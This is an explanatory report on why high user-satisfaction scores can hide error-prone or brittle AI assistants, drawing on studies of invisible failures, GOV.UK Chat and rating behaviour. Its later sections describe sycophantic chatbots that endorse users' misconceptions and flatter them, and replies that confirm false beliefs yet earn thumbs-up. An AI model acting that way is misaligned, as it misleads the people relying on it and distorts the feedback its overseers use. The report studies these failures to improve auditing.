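# Auditing deployed AI systems for brittleness that is hidden by high satisfaction scores

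## What do satisfaction scores measure, and how can they hide a brittle system?

An audit of a deployed AI system is a planned examination of a system already in use, carried out against a stated standard by someone other than the users who rate it. Many such systems are assistants built on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to write answers to questions. The companies and public bodies that run them already have one easily collected measure of quality, the satisfaction score. This is any summary of users' own judgements, such as the share of thumbs-up ratings or the mean star rating.

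But users can only judge what they can see. An answer about a tax deadline may read well and give the wrong date, and someone who doesn't know the date has no reason to complain. So a system can score well even if it is often wrong or fails badly for one group of people.

### How operators collect ratings

In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 popular products with AI features and found a feedback mechanism in 32. It was usually a pair of thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, often followed by a list of preset complaints or a text box. The products almost always asked for negative feedback but much less often for positive feedback, so the share of thumbs-up ratings depends partly on the design of the form.

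The researchers also tested a feedback tool with 13 eBay users. The testers disliked five-star ratings (one complained of "too many shades of gray") and preferred thumbs up or down, but they disagreed about whether a thumb rated the text just above it or the whole feature. Some who had a serious harm to report skipped the thumbs at first and looked for another way to report it, because they thought the thumbs were only a vote.

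In a side-by-side comparison, the user sees two answers and picks one. Public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena rank models by these votes. The result is relative, so the better of two wrong answers still wins. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) adds that people in ordinary use see only one answer at a time, so the votes may not match how they behave in ordinary use.

Satisfaction scores can also come from surveys after the conversation. The UK's Government Digital Service used one in its trials of GOV.UK Chat, an assistant that answers questions on topics such as tax, benefits and visas from published government guidance. The service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that 73% of the app users surveyed found the assistant useful and 64% were satisfied with it. The two questions sound similar, yet their results differ by nine points, although the team analysed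 only 45 responses from that trial. Satisfaction also rose when the team simulated faster answers, though speed has no bearing on whether an answer is right. The team assessed accuracy separately, with subject experts and automated tools, and put it at 90%.

Few people respond, whatever the format. Hong and colleagues counted 65 explicit dislikes in 40,000 sessions with a large Chinese assistant, or 0.16%. That figure leaves out likes, and the users had opted in to sharing their logs. An earlier Google study, *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025), found a thumbs up or down on about 200 of some 36,000 turns of conversation with an internal coding assistant, or 0.6%. Both groups give much the same reason: rating an answer interrupts the user's work and does little to get it done.

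### Errors, brittleness and audits

An answer is an error if it is wrong or fails the user's purpose, whether or not anyone notices. The error rate, e, is the share of answers that are errors. Incomplete answers can count as errors. In the GOV.UK Chat trials, the "inaccurate" answers often dealt with only some parts of a question.

An invisible failure is one where the user gives no sign of objecting. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) introduced the term and classed 79% of the failures in a large set of older ChatGPT conversations as invisible. Its examples include confident wrong answers and polished documents that miss what the user wanted. A failure can be invisible even if the user noticed it, since many people who spot a mistake close the window without complaining.

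Brittleness is a sharp drop in quality when the input, the user or the circumstances change in ways that shouldn't matter. Suppose an assistant answers a question about a childcare payment correctly when the question is in textbook English, but incorrectly when the same question has two spelling mistakes. That assistant is brittle, yet its overall error rate may still be low if most people spell well. Two systems can therefore have the same error rate even if one's errors are spread evenly across users and the other's fall mostly on a few.

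Audits overlap with pre-release testing and routine monitoring. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) separates them fairly cleanly. In pre-release testing, the team runs automated tests of a new version against fixed measures and questions with known answers before adopting the change. These tests cover only the questions somebody thought to include. In routine monitoring, software tracks the live assistant's performance and flags possible problems for a person to look at, but it can flag only problems that leave a trace it can detect. Between the two, experts read real conversations and mark the answers against a written quality framework.

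This expert review comes closest to an audit. It examines real use, as monitoring does, but the reviewer looks for errors without waiting for a signal. It is also slow and expensive. Frik and colleagues argue for user feedback because nobody can afford to run audits continuously, while ratings arrive all the time. They have a point about timeliness, but ratings don't help with errors that users can't see.

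### Goods whose quality the buyer cannot judge

Economists encountered this problem long before AI assistants existed. Phillip Nelson drew the first distinction in 1970, and *Advertising as Information* (Nelson, 1974) restates it. Buyers can determine a product's "search qualities", such as the style of a dress, by inspecting it before purchase, but they learn its "experience qualities", such as the taste of a brand of canned tuna, only afterwards. The tuna buyer's main means of control is to stop buying that brand.

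Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added a class of goods for which even that control is weak. The buyer of these credence goods may be unable to judge their quality even after use. Car repair is the standard example. As Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) explain in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, the owner can tell that the car runs again, but a car with a needlessly replaced engine runs just as well as one that got the small adjustment it needed.

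AI answers fall into all three classes. A reader can judge the tone and length of a drafted letter on sight. A programmer can run code and see whether it works, at least on the cases tried. But a person who asks whether they qualify for a benefit, is told they don't, and never applies will probably never find out that the answer was wrong. Some users do find out, for example from a penalty notice months later, but by then they have already rated the answer or skipped the rating. The people who can't check a factual answer have the most reason to ask for one, and for them such answers are mostly credence goods.

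The class depends on the buyer as well as the product. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than physicians and their families to undergo one of seven major operations. Likewise, a tax adviser who uses an AI assistant will catch mistakes that a first-time claimant would accept.

The analogy with credence goods is limited because most of that literature is about sellers who exploit the buyer's ignorance for profit, while an assistant can give a wrong answer without anyone having a motive. But the assistant's user is in the same position as the buyer. Someone who can't tell good answers from bad ones will come back after either, so repeat use and high ratings are poor evidence of correctness.

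### A simple model of the score

In an invented example, a tax-and-benefits assistant gives 100,000 answers a week, and 6% of them are wrong (e = 0.06). Users notice one in five of the wrong answers, so the noticing rate, d, is 0.2. They rate 2% of all answers, which is higher than the figures from Google and China.

Assume for now that users approve of whatever they see no fault in, and that those who rate are a fair sample of everybody. A thumbs-down then requires that the answer is wrong and that the user notices. The expected share of thumbs-up is

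S = 1 − e × d

which here comes to 1 − 0.06 × 0.2 = 0.988, or 98.8%. In a typical week the operator receives 2,000 ratings, of which about 24 are thumbs-down. In the same week the assistant has given 6,000 wrong answers, and users took 4,800 of them for correct.

Now let the error rate double to 12% while the noticing rate halves to 10%. The product e × d is the same, so the score is again 98.8%. A score fixes only that product, and any pair of values that multiplies to 0.012 fits it equally well:

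| Noticing rate (d) | Error rate (e) | Wrong answers a week | Unnoticed | Score (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4% | 2,400 | 1,200 | 98.8% |
| 20% | 6% | 6,000 | 4,800 | 98.8% |
| 10% | 12% | 12,000 | 10,800 | 98.8% |
| 5% | 24% | 24,000 | 22,800 | 98.8% |

The score can also fall when the system improves. Suppose the operator adds links to official guidance, and users then catch 40% of errors instead of 20%. If the error rate stays at 6%, the score drops to 97.6%. The answers are no worse and users are better protected, but the change looks like a regression on a dashboard.

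Both assumptions are too strong, and the assumption of a fair sample is false in many deployments. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, point out that people rate mostly when something delighted them or, more often, annoyed them. They mention a deployment where estimated quality was 34% based on ratings and 83% after correction. In the invented case, if users who notice an error are five times as likely to rate as everyone else, the score falls from 98.8% to about 94.3%. It falls by the same amount in every row of the table, so the rows still can't be told apart by their scores.

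Even a perfect correction for which users leave ratings would not solve the problem. Morandi and Viswanathan define the "true quality" of an answer by whether a person would find it satisfactory. Their method estimates what users who left no rating would have said, but those users can't see the hidden errors either.

The other assumption was that users approve of every correct answer. They don't. Nam and colleagues note that a user may be frustrated by a correct response they do not understand, and a claimant may well mark down a correct answer because it is bad news. Let f be the rate at which users reject correct answers. Then

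S = (1 − e)(1 − f) + e(1 − d)

where the first term covers correct answers that users accept and the second covers wrong answers that they accept. With f = 3% the invented assistant scores about 96.0%. If everyone rated, the week would bring 4,020 thumbs-down, and 2,820 of them, about 70%, would be complaints about correct answers. An operator who treated thumbs-down as a list of errors would spend most of the time on answers that had nothing wrong with them.

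Multiplying out the formula and collecting terms gives a more revealing form:

S = 1 − f − e(d − f)

The error rate affects the score only through the difference d − f. With d = 20% and f = 3%, doubling the errors from 6% to 12% lowers the score by one percentage point, from 96.0% to 95.0%. If d equals f, the error rate has no effect on the score. If users reject correct answers at a higher rate than they catch wrong ones, the score rises as errors increase. This is plausible for a topic where the correct answer is often "you are not entitled to this" and the typical wrong answer is pleasant to hear.

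### What an average does to a small group

So far e has been a single number for the whole system. In practice it is an average over slices, a slice being a subset of use, such as one topic, language or user group, that someone measures separately. The overall error rate is each slice's share of the answers times its own error rate, summed over the slices. (Morandi and Viswanathan build their overall quality figure in the same way, from topics.)

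Suppose 2% of the questions the assistant receives come from people who write in halting English, and it gets half of those wrong. Those errors add 0.02 × 0.5, or one percentage point, to the overall error rate. If the assistant gets 5.1% of all other questions wrong, those errors add about five points, and the overall rate is still 6%. The assistant is badly brittle because its accuracy depends on how fluently people write, which should not affect what they owe in tax.

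Little of this shows up in the score. Suppose an assistant serves the 2% no worse than everyone else, so its error rate is 5.1% throughout. Under the simple formula with d = 20%, it scores 99.0%, while the brittle assistant scores 98.8%. In 2,000 weekly ratings, that is about 20 thumbs-down compared with 24. Chance alone moves a count of that size by four or five from one week to the next.

Something similar happens with real ratings. Kirk and colleagues (2024), cited by Frik and colleagues, surveyed 1,500 people from 75 countries and found that average scores hid the ratings and preferences of minority groups.

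Splitting the ratings by slice helps if the operator thinks of the right slice. The users with halting English receive 2,000 answers a week and rate about 40 of them. If half the answers are wrong, the operator should expect four thumbs-down a week from these users, compared with 0.4 if the assistant served them properly. That difference would show over a month or so. But this assumes that these users notice errors as often as others do. If they catch only one wrong answer in fifty, the expected number falls to 0.4 a week, and the slice's ratings look as good as any other's.

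## How far do user ratings and actual quality come apart?

The formulas above show that a satisfaction score can hide errors, but not how much error real scores hide. To measure that, researchers have to assess the same system twice, once through user ratings and once by another method. They have tried AI judges (language models that grade another model's answers), users' own accounts of what went wrong, software that checks whether a task was completed, and subject experts. All of these methods produce errors too, and the size of the measured gap between ratings and quality depends partly on which one a study uses.

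### Failures that users let pass

The largest count comes from Potts and Sudhof, who randomly sampled 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. WildChat's users got free access in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Before sampling, Potts and Sudhof excluded immediate refusals and adversarial or explicit material. They used the users' messages rather than ratings, and checked whether the user in each failed conversation reacted to the failure, for example by correcting the assistant, showing frustration or repeating the request.

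Language models labelled the conversations in two stages. First, three models checked each conversation turn by turn for 63 signals. Fifty concerned the assistant, such as contradicting itself or making a factual error, and 13 concerned the user, such as correcting the assistant or abandoning the thread. Then an AI judge, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, decided whether the conversation had failed and whether the user had reacted. The judge saw only a short report of the signals, not the conversation, which made the labels more consistent. Opus and a second judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, agreed on 94% of cases when they read the reports, compared with 86% when they read the raw conversations.

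The judge marked 63% of the conversations as failed. The user visibly reacted in 12% of those, caught some problems but missed others in another 9%, and didn't react in the remaining 79%. Users therefore objected to something in about a fifth of failed conversations, which is close to the noticing rate for the invented tax assistant, though some WildChat users surely noticed a failure and kept quiet.

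In the most common pattern, which Potts and Sudhof call "the walkaway", the user stops writing while their request is still unresolved. The next most common are the silent mismatch, where the assistant gives a plausible answer to a question the user didn't ask, and the confidence trap, where it states something false with complete confidence and the user accepts it. Each of these three patterns was more common than visible failures. Rarer patterns include conversations that drift off the subject and loops in which the assistant keeps repeating an answer the user has already corrected.

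The 79% share of invisible failures includes conversations where the user sent only one message, which made up 63% of the total. A failure there is invisible almost by definition, because someone who never writes again has no chance to object. In conversations with more than one turn, the invisible share drops to 50%. For an operator who relies on complaints, 79% is a fair estimate of the share of failures they miss, since most conversations have only one user message. The 50% figure is a better measure of how often people overlook or tolerate a failure when they could have objected.

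The labels are a bigger worry. The 94% is agreement between two models that read the same report, and neither had reference answers to check against. Agreement was much weaker at the first stage, where a model decides whether an answer contains a factual error. Chance-corrected agreement (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) was 0.49 for that signal, compared with 0.84 for the final verdicts. If the signals are wrong, verdicts based on them are wrong too, even when the models agree. Both researchers are also affiliated with a company, Bigspin AI, and recommend their categories to product developers for monitoring, so an independent replication would be welcome.

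WildChat's models are old, so Potts and Sudhof had four newer models answer the prompts from 2,000 one-message conversations. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and the vast majority of the remaining failures were again invisible. The second result means very little, because the users wrote their only messages years before the new answers existed and so could not have objected to them.

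The fall in failures is more informative, although Opus 4.6 graded its own answers along with the others. If nearly all one-message failures are invisible, the main study's figures imply that roughly 57% of one-message conversations failed. The starting failure rate here differs from that by 15 points, which chance can't explain in a sample of 2,000. Newer models very probably do fail less often on these prompts, but the exact rates are uncertain.

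### High ratings for failed tasks

Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) collected actual user ratings in *MonitrLLM*, using a browser extension they built for reporting on ChatGPT conversations. Users submit the conversation with notes on what they wanted and how it went, and a satisfaction rating from 1 to 5. In a two-week pilot at a US university, 25 students submitted 194 usable reports. Two of the researchers independently coded every report for the type of failure, then settled their disagreements.

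The mean rating was 4.19, and 80% of the ratings were a 4 or a 5, but 45 of the conversations, or 23.1% by the study's count, failed in some respect. Only 12 reports had a rating of 1 or 2, so at least 33 of the failed conversations must have been rated 3 or higher. One student needed 16 follow-up messages, noted that the responses were inaccurate about 10% of the time, and rated the conversation a 4.

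| What went wrong | Conversations | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing reported | 149 | 4.54 |
| Repeated attempts, no usable result | 10 | 2.60 |
| Assistant misread the request | 15 | 2.80 |
| Student dissatisfied, reason unclear | 11 | 3.18 |
| Factual error or invented content | 7 | 3.57 |
| Refusal or inability to do the task | 1 | 4.00 |
| Missing or inadequate sources | 1 | 4.00 |

Students seem to have lowered their ratings more for wasted effort than for false statements. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that some students had only partly detected the factual errors. That is plausible, but seven cases are too few to establish it. Longer conversations were also a warning sign. Those with follow-up messages failed 30.0% of the time, compared with 12.0% for single exchanges.

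The study's main weakness is how it counted failures. The coders recorded one only if the student's note or rating signalled that something had gone wrong, so they counted an error the student missed as a success. The 23.1% therefore leaves out the failures this report is most concerned with, and the 3.57 for factual errors leaves out the errors that students presumably rated highest. Because a low rating could itself qualify a conversation as a failure, the counting method also produces part of the gap between the average ratings of failed conversations (3.02) and the rest (4.54). The students also chose which conversations to report. The pilot does show that a rating can fail to reflect a failure even when the user knows about it.

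To count the failures that raters miss, a study needs a check that doesn't depend on their ratings. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), a paper by Amazon researchers, uses simulated customer service conversations for a shop and an airline. A largely automatic check establishes whether the AI agent completed the customer's task, for instance by inspecting the database afterwards. Three annotators who didn't know the outcomes rated 150 of the conversations. The agent had failed in 57.5% of the conversations the panel rated as satisfying (5 or more out of 7) and in 57.3% of the whole sample, so the panel's approval gave no indication of whether the agent had completed the task.

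The researchers chose the mix of conversations, so the 57% is not an estimate of how often such agents fail in use. The important result is the comparison between the two rates, which is about as bad as it could be. But the customers were language models, and the raters were only observers. A real customer would find out whether the refund arrived, although probably after the chance to rate the conversation had passed.

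### Harmful conversations that users rate highly

So far ratings have been weak evidence of quality, and in some conversations they may even be higher where quality is lower. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Anthropic, looked for "disempowerment potential" in conversations with the company's assistant, Claude. The term covers the risk that a user comes away with false beliefs, hands moral judgements over to the assistant, or lets it script decisions that ought to express the user's own values. In a severe case, the assistant might tell a frightened user that coworkers and intelligence agencies really are conspiring against them. In a general sample of 1.5 million conversations, each kind of risk appeared at the severe level in fewer than one in a thousand.

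The team sampled 563,612 interactions that users had marked with a thumbs up or down between October 2024 and November 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8% of them. One Claude model screened out irrelevant material, and another classified the rest by severity. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. This was true of all three kinds of disempowerment potential and consistent across subject areas.

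The team also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. Approval was again above the baseline where users appeared to have adopted a false belief. It was substantially below the baseline where users had gone against their own values by acting on the assistant's lead or adopting its moral judgement. These users often expressed regret, such as "I should have listened to my own intuition". Users seem to give lower ratings when they recognise the harm, and people who have just adopted a false belief don't recognise it.

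I would put less weight on the false-belief result than on the first one.

 

The classifier recognised adopted beliefs partly by remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", and someone who writes that is likely to click thumbs-up anyway. Likewise, someone who expresses regret is likely to click thumbs-down. Both results are also limited because a rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. Users also chose whether to leave a rating, which can raise or lower the average score. At one consumer-goods firm in a vendor's study, *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (Hong and Potteiger, 2026), customers rated 6% of support contacts and gave them an average of 3.62 out of 5. A language model's estimate for all contacts was 2.91.

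Claude's monthly thumbs-up share rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later, while the share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential also rose. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. Users may have become more willing to disclose personal troubles, or better models may have drawn fewer complaints about simple incompetence, which would leave personal conversations as a larger part of what people rate. Either way, the trend should concern anyone who runs a dashboard, because the thumbs-up share alone would have shown only improvement.

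The same study tested a preference model, which is trained to predict which answers people prefer and is used to steer an assistant's training. The team generated 3,600 conversations that invited a disempowering reply and kept the 360 most likely to get one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and the preference model selected the highest-scoring reply from increasingly large batches of them. If the model favoured disempowering replies, their share of the selected replies would have grown with batch size, but it barely changed. This preference model, trained for honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, neither reproduced nor corrected the bias toward disempowering replies in users' thumbs ratings.

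One test case shows how debatable the standard is. A user who had a report due and hadn't eaten by 1pm asked the assistant to decide what they should do next. One reply told them to stop and eat. The other gave much the same advice but left the decision to the user. The grader classed the first reply as disempowering, but the preference model scored it far higher (0.84 against −0.14). Plenty of people would also prefer the first reply. High ratings for replies like that are poor evidence that users can't judge quality, much weaker than high ratings for replies that confirm a user's delusions.

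### Satisfaction and accuracy at GOV.UK Chat

The British government has published both user satisfaction and expert-assessed accuracy for its assistant over several years, which few operators do. In the first pilot, just under 65% of the users surveyed were satisfied, according to Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024). Experts who checked a sample of the answers found them less accurate than a government site needs. In the later app pilot, 64% of users were satisfied, and by then the accuracy score had risen from 76% to 90%.

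It is tempting to conclude that accuracy improved by 14 points and users didn't notice. The details don't allow it:

| | First pilot (2023) | App pilot (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 invited to a private pilot | 641 testers of the GOV.UK app |
| Underlying model | OpenAI's GPT-3.5 | Anthropic's Claude |
| Survey responses | 157 | 45 |
| Satisfied | just under 65% | 64% |
| Found it useful | nearly 70% | 73% |
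| Assessed accuracy | below the required standard, no percentage | 90% |

The 76% figure does not belong in this table. The Government Digital Service calls it "our earliest benchmark" without giving a date, so nobody can pair it with the 65% from 2023. It is also unclear whether the assessors used the same questions for the 76% and the 90%. The two groups of users also differed, as did the product. The newer models answered more accurately but more slowly, taking 10.7 seconds on average, so better accuracy may have raised satisfaction while the wait lowered it.

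The surveys are also very small. Even if the respondents were random samples of users, the results would be compatible with anything from a fall of about 17 points in satisfaction to a rise of about 15. By the earlier formula, with a noticing rate of 20% and a 3% rejection rate for correct answers, cutting errors from 24% to 10% raises the score by only 0.14 × 0.17, or 2.4 points. Each survey would need roughly 6,000 responses to have an 80% chance of detecting a change that small. The GOV.UK figures are therefore consistent with satisfaction barely responding to accuracy, but also with it responding quite strongly.

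The accuracy figure rests on better evidence. The team judges answers on six criteria listed by Government Digital Service: groundedness in the retrieved guidance, relevance and answer rate, factual accuracy, factual completeness, reliability, and reputational safety. An AI judge helps mark answers in the automated tests. ITPro's *UK government trials chatbots in bid to bolster small business support* reports that the human experts included staff from HMRC, the tax authority, and that the team also compared answers with examples written by content designers. In the app pilot, the team reviewed answers to 1,338 questions within the assistant's scope.

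Assessors count an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published government content, so the remaining 10% includes answers that are correct but incomplete, though these can still do harm. After the public launch, the tax expert Dan Neidle asked the assistant whether a £1,000 rise on a £99,000 salary would affect his tax-free childcare. According to LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice*, it told him the scheme had no upper income limit, when parents lose their eligibility at a £100,000 threshold. Neidle picked his own questions, so his examples can't be used to estimate the error rate. But a parent who didn't already know the rule would have had no reason to give that answer a thumbs-down.

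### Where ratings carry more information

Ratings track quality better when users can check the result. Among the ten most common subject areas in WildChat, software development had the strongest association with visible failures. Potts and Sudhof attribute this to expert users and to code being easy to verify. They worry more about the areas with few visible failures.

Worsening quality is harder to detect from ratings when users notice fewer errors. Suppose a coding assistant has the same 6% error rate as the tax assistant and the same 3% of correct answers rejected, but its users notice 80% of errors instead of 20%. If the error rate doubles, the coding assistant's score drops from 92.4% to 87.8%, and the thumbs-down among 2,000 weekly ratings rise from about 152 to 245, which no operator would mistake for chance. For the tax assistant, the same doubling raises the count from about 80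 to 101, which could be chance.

Satisfaction scores are safer for tracking one kind of task over time than for comparing different kinds. In the MonitrLLM pilot, students reported failures in 32.0% of their coding conversations and only 11.5% of those about planning and advice, yet they gave coding the higher mean rating, 4.16 against 4.00. An operator who used those ratings to decide which feature to fix first would have started with planning. The sample is small, with eight failures in coding and three in planning and advice. Students may also well have caught more of the failures in code, because it's easier to notice that a program doesn't run than to find flaws in a plan they hadn't yet tried.

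## Why do users fail to notice wrong answers?

Users have to judge most answers just by reading them. They may miss an error because they don't know enough to spot it, trust the answer for its length or source, enjoy being agreed with, or decide that checking isn't worth the time. These causes need different remedies. For example, a link to official guidance makes checking quicker, but it doesn't help users who never doubt the answer.

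### Not knowing enough to judge

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured how well people can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones (*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, 2024). Participants read a question with the model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The questions came from academic and professional exams or trivia quizzes, and most participants had no specialist knowledge of the subjects.

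The researchers scored the estimates using AUC, the probability that a participant put more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. With the models' ordinary explanations, participants averaged about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' own internal confidence, which users never see, scored 0.75 to 0.78. The models therefore held usable information about which answers were doubtful, but very little of it reached users.

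Participants also gave a final answer to each exam question, and they accepted the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model had been right in 39% of those cases, so their corrections slightly reduced accuracy.

With an AUC of 0.59, users of the invented tax assistant would be poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Suppose their confidence in right answers and in wrong answers follows two bell curves of equal width, and they reject an answer whenever their confidence in it falls below some threshold. The centres of the two curves are about 0.32 standard deviations apart. If users reject 3% of correct answers, as in the earlier example, they reject about 6% of wrong ones. To reject 20% of wrong answers, they would have to reject about 12% of correct ones. If they reject 3% of correct answers and 6% of wrong ones, doubling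 the assistant's error rate from 6% to 12% lowers its satisfaction score by less than 0.2 percentage points.

Real users may do better than the participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues. The study deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. A claimant also knows more about their own circumstances than a participant knows about exam physics. The models tested (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o) are also old.

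Medical advice is closer to what people really ask about. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took patients' questions and doctors' replies from the website HealthTap and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians graded the AI answers for accuracy. In one of three experiments, 96 lay people rated a mixture of answers without knowing who had written them:

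| | Doctors' answers | AI answers graded accurate | AI answers graded less accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Complete and satisfactory (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

Shekar and colleagues emphasise that the less accurate AI answers did about as well as the doctors'. Comparing them with the more accurate AI answers is a better test of whether participants noticed errors. Participants rated the answers in which physicians saw problems only slightly lower, and were nearly as willing to follow the worse advice.

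The grades are open to doubt, though, because the physicians who assigned them knew they were reading AI answers. When six other physicians rated AI and doctors' answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy, whereas physicians who did know rated the AI answers significantly lower. Some of the "low accuracy" answers may therefore have been better than their grade, in which case the lay readers were less gullible than the paper's title suggests. The lay readers were also only imagining themselves as the patient.

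### Long and confident answers

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the explanations but kept the answers the same. Each explanation came in one of three lengths and opened with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". For GPT-3.5, the long versions had a median of 115 words and the short ones had a median of 34. The third kind gave only the answer and the statement of confidence.

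Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. If ratings rise with confidence, an operator could raise a satisfaction score by lengthening answers, without leaving users better informed.

Participants also put much less confidence in answers that began with "I am not sure", so people do respond to hedges. But a model's ordinary explanation contains few reliable cues about when to doubt it.

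An answer doesn't have to be long to persuade. In the medical study, the AI answers were no longer than the doctors', but participants found both the accurate and the less accurate ones easier to understand. Being easy to read is useful in an answer about tax or medicine, but it has little to do with whether the answer is right.

### Answers that agree with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user instead of being accurate or giving useful criticism. It can hide errors because users see no reason to object to a wrong answer that repeats their own mistake.

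Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, had 24 students who were fairly new to machine learning each improve two faulty programs, with four planted errors in each. For one program they used a chatbot that endorsed their misconceptions, and for the other a chatbot that corrected them. The two chatbots were otherwise meant to behave alike. Students did significantly worse with the agreeable chatbot and relied on unhelpful advice in 47% of interactions, compared with 3% with the other. Yet they rated the two chatbots as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% noticed no difference between them.

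These students could run their code and see performance figures, which should have made errors easier to catch. But a novice doesn't know what figures a good fix would produce, so a disappointing result doesn't give them reason to suspect the advice. The sample is small and the researchers designed the agreeable chatbot to be extreme, so the experiment is better evidence of what users can miss than of how often they miss it.

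The students didn't prefer the worse chatbot, but Naveed and Fain (2026) found in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* that a more accurate chatbot received lower ratings. They made four personas from one model, GPT-5.4-mini, by changing its standing instructions. They told the "objective" persona to put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful. They told one sycophantic persona to be mildly agreeable and another to be strongly agreeable, and gave the baseline no special instructions.

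On ordinary knowledge questions the four were about equally accurate. Naveed and Fain then gave them questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and had a simulated user repeatedly argue for a wrong answer. The personas now came apart:

| Persona | Accuracy on ordinary questions | Accuracy after pushback | Satisfaction relative to objective (5-point scale) | Discussions that changed the user's opinion | Gain in writing quality (0 to 5) |
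|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | – | 36.1% | 0.34 |
| Baseline | 54.3% | 59.6% | +0.64 | 37.7% | 0.29 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | +0.47 | 35.7% | 0.32 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | +0.52 | 38.9% | 0.24 |

The last three columns come from two studies with real users, each of whom talked to only one persona. In the first, 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. They rated the objective persona less satisfying and less respectful than each of the others, and less trustworthy than the baseline. Its average satisfaction score was 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the baseline.

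The persona made no significant difference to how often people changed their opinions. Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective persona and 3.6% with the baseline, but the overall test narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple comparisons. In the second study, 198 people drafted two emails, got feedback from their persona and revised the drafts. An AI judge found that the emails improved under all four personas, with no significant difference in final quality, so the objective persona's disagreement had no measurable benefit in this task to offset its lower ratings. The emails were fairly easy to write, and a harder task might have shown a difference between the personas.

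For the accuracy-approval gap, Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on questions with right answers and satisfaction in debates without them, so they did not observe anyone preferring a false answer to a true one. They also couldn't separate the effect of agreement from that of tone, and the objective persona may have seemed cold. For an operator, the comparison between the other personas is almost more worrying, because users' ratings did not distinguish the baseline from a persona that ended up wrong on nine questions in ten after someone argued with it.

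Agreement, as well as tone, probably keeps users from noticing wrong answers. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people either imagined themselves in a conflict and read one AI reply or discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Those who got sycophantic replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated the replies about 9% higher for quality, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again.

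Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published an expanded version in *Science* under the same title, with a third experiment and 2,405 participants in all. The effects held whether the reply's style was warm or machine-like. But in the imagined conflicts, the comparison reply was that the participant was in the wrong, so the difference in ratings could come from participants liking agreement, disliking criticism, or both.

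In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly about a personal situation with three unlabelled assistants, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. These people tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than people who picked another assistant to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

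This fits with Naveed and Fain's finding that sycophantic personas received no extra approval. Their baseline already agreed with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues used a second model call to remove validating language from their neutral assistant's responses. People seem to like an agreeable assistant more than a neutral one, but ordinary models are already agreeable enough that making them more so adds little.

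### A trusted name

Users of GOV.UK Chat trusted it for reasons unrelated to its answers. Government Digital Service's *How we’re designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) lists three mistaken beliefs from its research. Some users thought that answers could not be inaccurate because the information came from GOV.UK. Some thought that an answer would be wrong only if they had asked the question badly. Others were confident that they would spot any inaccuracy, but an AUC of 0.59, where 0.5 is chance, casts doubt on that. Users also took the site's crown logo as a sign that the tool was trustworthy.

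In the first pilot of its GOV.UK assistant, Government Digital Service found that some users dismissed the risk of error because they associated GOV.UK with credibility and a duty of care. It is reasonable to trust guidance that officials have written and checked, but a mistake to extend that trust to a program's summary of it. Tax Adviser, a trade magazine, also points out that the assistant draws on general GOV.UK guidance rather than the tax authority's more detailed manuals, so an answer may look authoritative without fully reflecting the rules.

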